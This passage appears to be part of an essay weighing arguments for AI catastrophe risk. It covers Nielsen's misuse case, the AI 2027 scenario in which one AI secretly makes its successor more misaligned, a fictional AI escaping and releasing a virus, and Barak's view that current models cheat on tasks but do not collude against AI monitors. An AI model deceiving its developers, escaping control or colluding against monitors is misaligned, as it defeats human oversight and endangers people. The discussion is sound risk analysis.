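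Nielsen's main example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence to design and release a virus. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gained more than 10,000 recruits, some of whom tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. A company could train its AI to refuse the cult's request, but other developers might not, and users might remove the safeguards from a freely available model.

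Nielsen thinks the strongest objection is that humanity would respond as it has to earlier dangers, by controlling laboratory equipment, screening orders for genetic material and using AI for defence. He expects this to work well at first but doubts that institutions will keep pace with superintelligence.

Dismissing the wider risk because of doubts about rogue AI is a mistake, since misaligned AI is only one route to catastrophe. It is less clear how many people make this mistake, because Nielsen's evidence comes mostly from his own conversations and a few public figures. Many researchers evidently don't make it, since far more of those in AI Impacts' survey were seriously concerned about dangerous groups using AI than about misaligned AI.

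The wider argument also has a weak point, since nobody knows of a recipe for ruin. Nielsen describes emailing with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who thought the Vulnerable World Hypothesis extremely unlikely. Nielsen thought it was probably true. Neither could prove the other wrong, and Nielsen attributed the disagreement to their different backgrounds. A person who moves from fear of rogue AI to fear of dangerous knowledge therefore still relies on an uncertain premise.

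The choice between these premises affects what people should do. Nielsen argues that alignment work makes AI easier to sell and so brings dangerous abilities sooner, without making the world less vulnerable to them. Someone who thinks most of the risk comes from misaligned AI would see the same work as essential.

### *AI 2027* and its critics

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a good test of how much a detailed scenario matters to the general claim. In the story, each AI system helps build and align its successor, which is more powerful and potentially less trustworthy. Eventually a very misaligned system called Agent-4 secretly makes Agent-5 even more misaligned.

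AI 2027 presented 2027 as roughly the most likely year for AGI, but its authors' median estimates were somewhat later, so they expected events to move more slowly than in the story. Their general concern also didn't depend on the story. Years earlier, when they reviewed Carlsmith's report, Kokotajlo put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 65%, and Lifland put it at 30%, or 35% to 40% for any catastrophe caused by AI. An error in one of the story's many details should therefore hardly change those figures.

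Some critics attacked the forecasts behind the scenario's dates. If they are right, people have more time to prepare, which lowers the risk somewhat, but the same sequence of events could still happen in 2035. Criticism of how the scenario's AI systems come to deceive their developers is more serious, because many other scenarios include the same step.

Barak, who works at OpenAI and Harvard, makes this second kind of criticism. He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI called Sable escapes and releases a virus so that desperate people will give it computing power. *AI 2027* relies less on a sudden jump in ability, and its events take place in plausible companies and government agencies. By July 2026 he thought the *AI 2027* scenario had become less likely, but he could not rule it out.

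His reason is that the models he had seen showed what he calls "bounded misalignment". A model might cheat on a task or break obvious rules to finish it, but its failures were related to the task. It did not generally pretend to do the work while pursuing an unrelated long-term goal. If that remains true, developers can use one AI system to monitor another, because the two will not work together against them. More monitoring will then catch more failures.

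If Barak is right, and stays right as AI improves, then Carlsmith's third and fourth conditions, the "Superintelligence" scenario and Christiano's influence-seeking scenario all become less likely. His criticism of *AI 2027* therefore also weakens the general claim about misaligned AI. But his evidence comes from models available in mid-2026, and his conclusion depends on more capable models continuing to fail in the same way. Barak accepts that scheming may still emerge and that testing for it will get harder.

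Barak doesn't think bounded misalignment is safe either. When AI systems do much of the work of developing their successors, he expects misalignment to grow or shrink over time rather than stay exactly the same. After ten generations, it would be about 2.6 times as great if it grew by 10% each generation, and about a third as great if it shrank by 10%. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but considers the question open. Like the scenario in *AI 2027*, this one involves AI systems developing their successors, but it doesn't require them to have a secret plan.

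Barak also remains worried about AI catastrophe in the wider sense, including misuse and the concentration of power. If AGI turns out badly, he guesses that many problems will combine into what he calls a "hot mess", with no single event or cause responsible. This outcome is much more likely than any one detailed story because it covers so many possible futures. For the same reason, evidence against it would be hard to find, whereas readers of *AI 2027* can compare its predictions with events each year.
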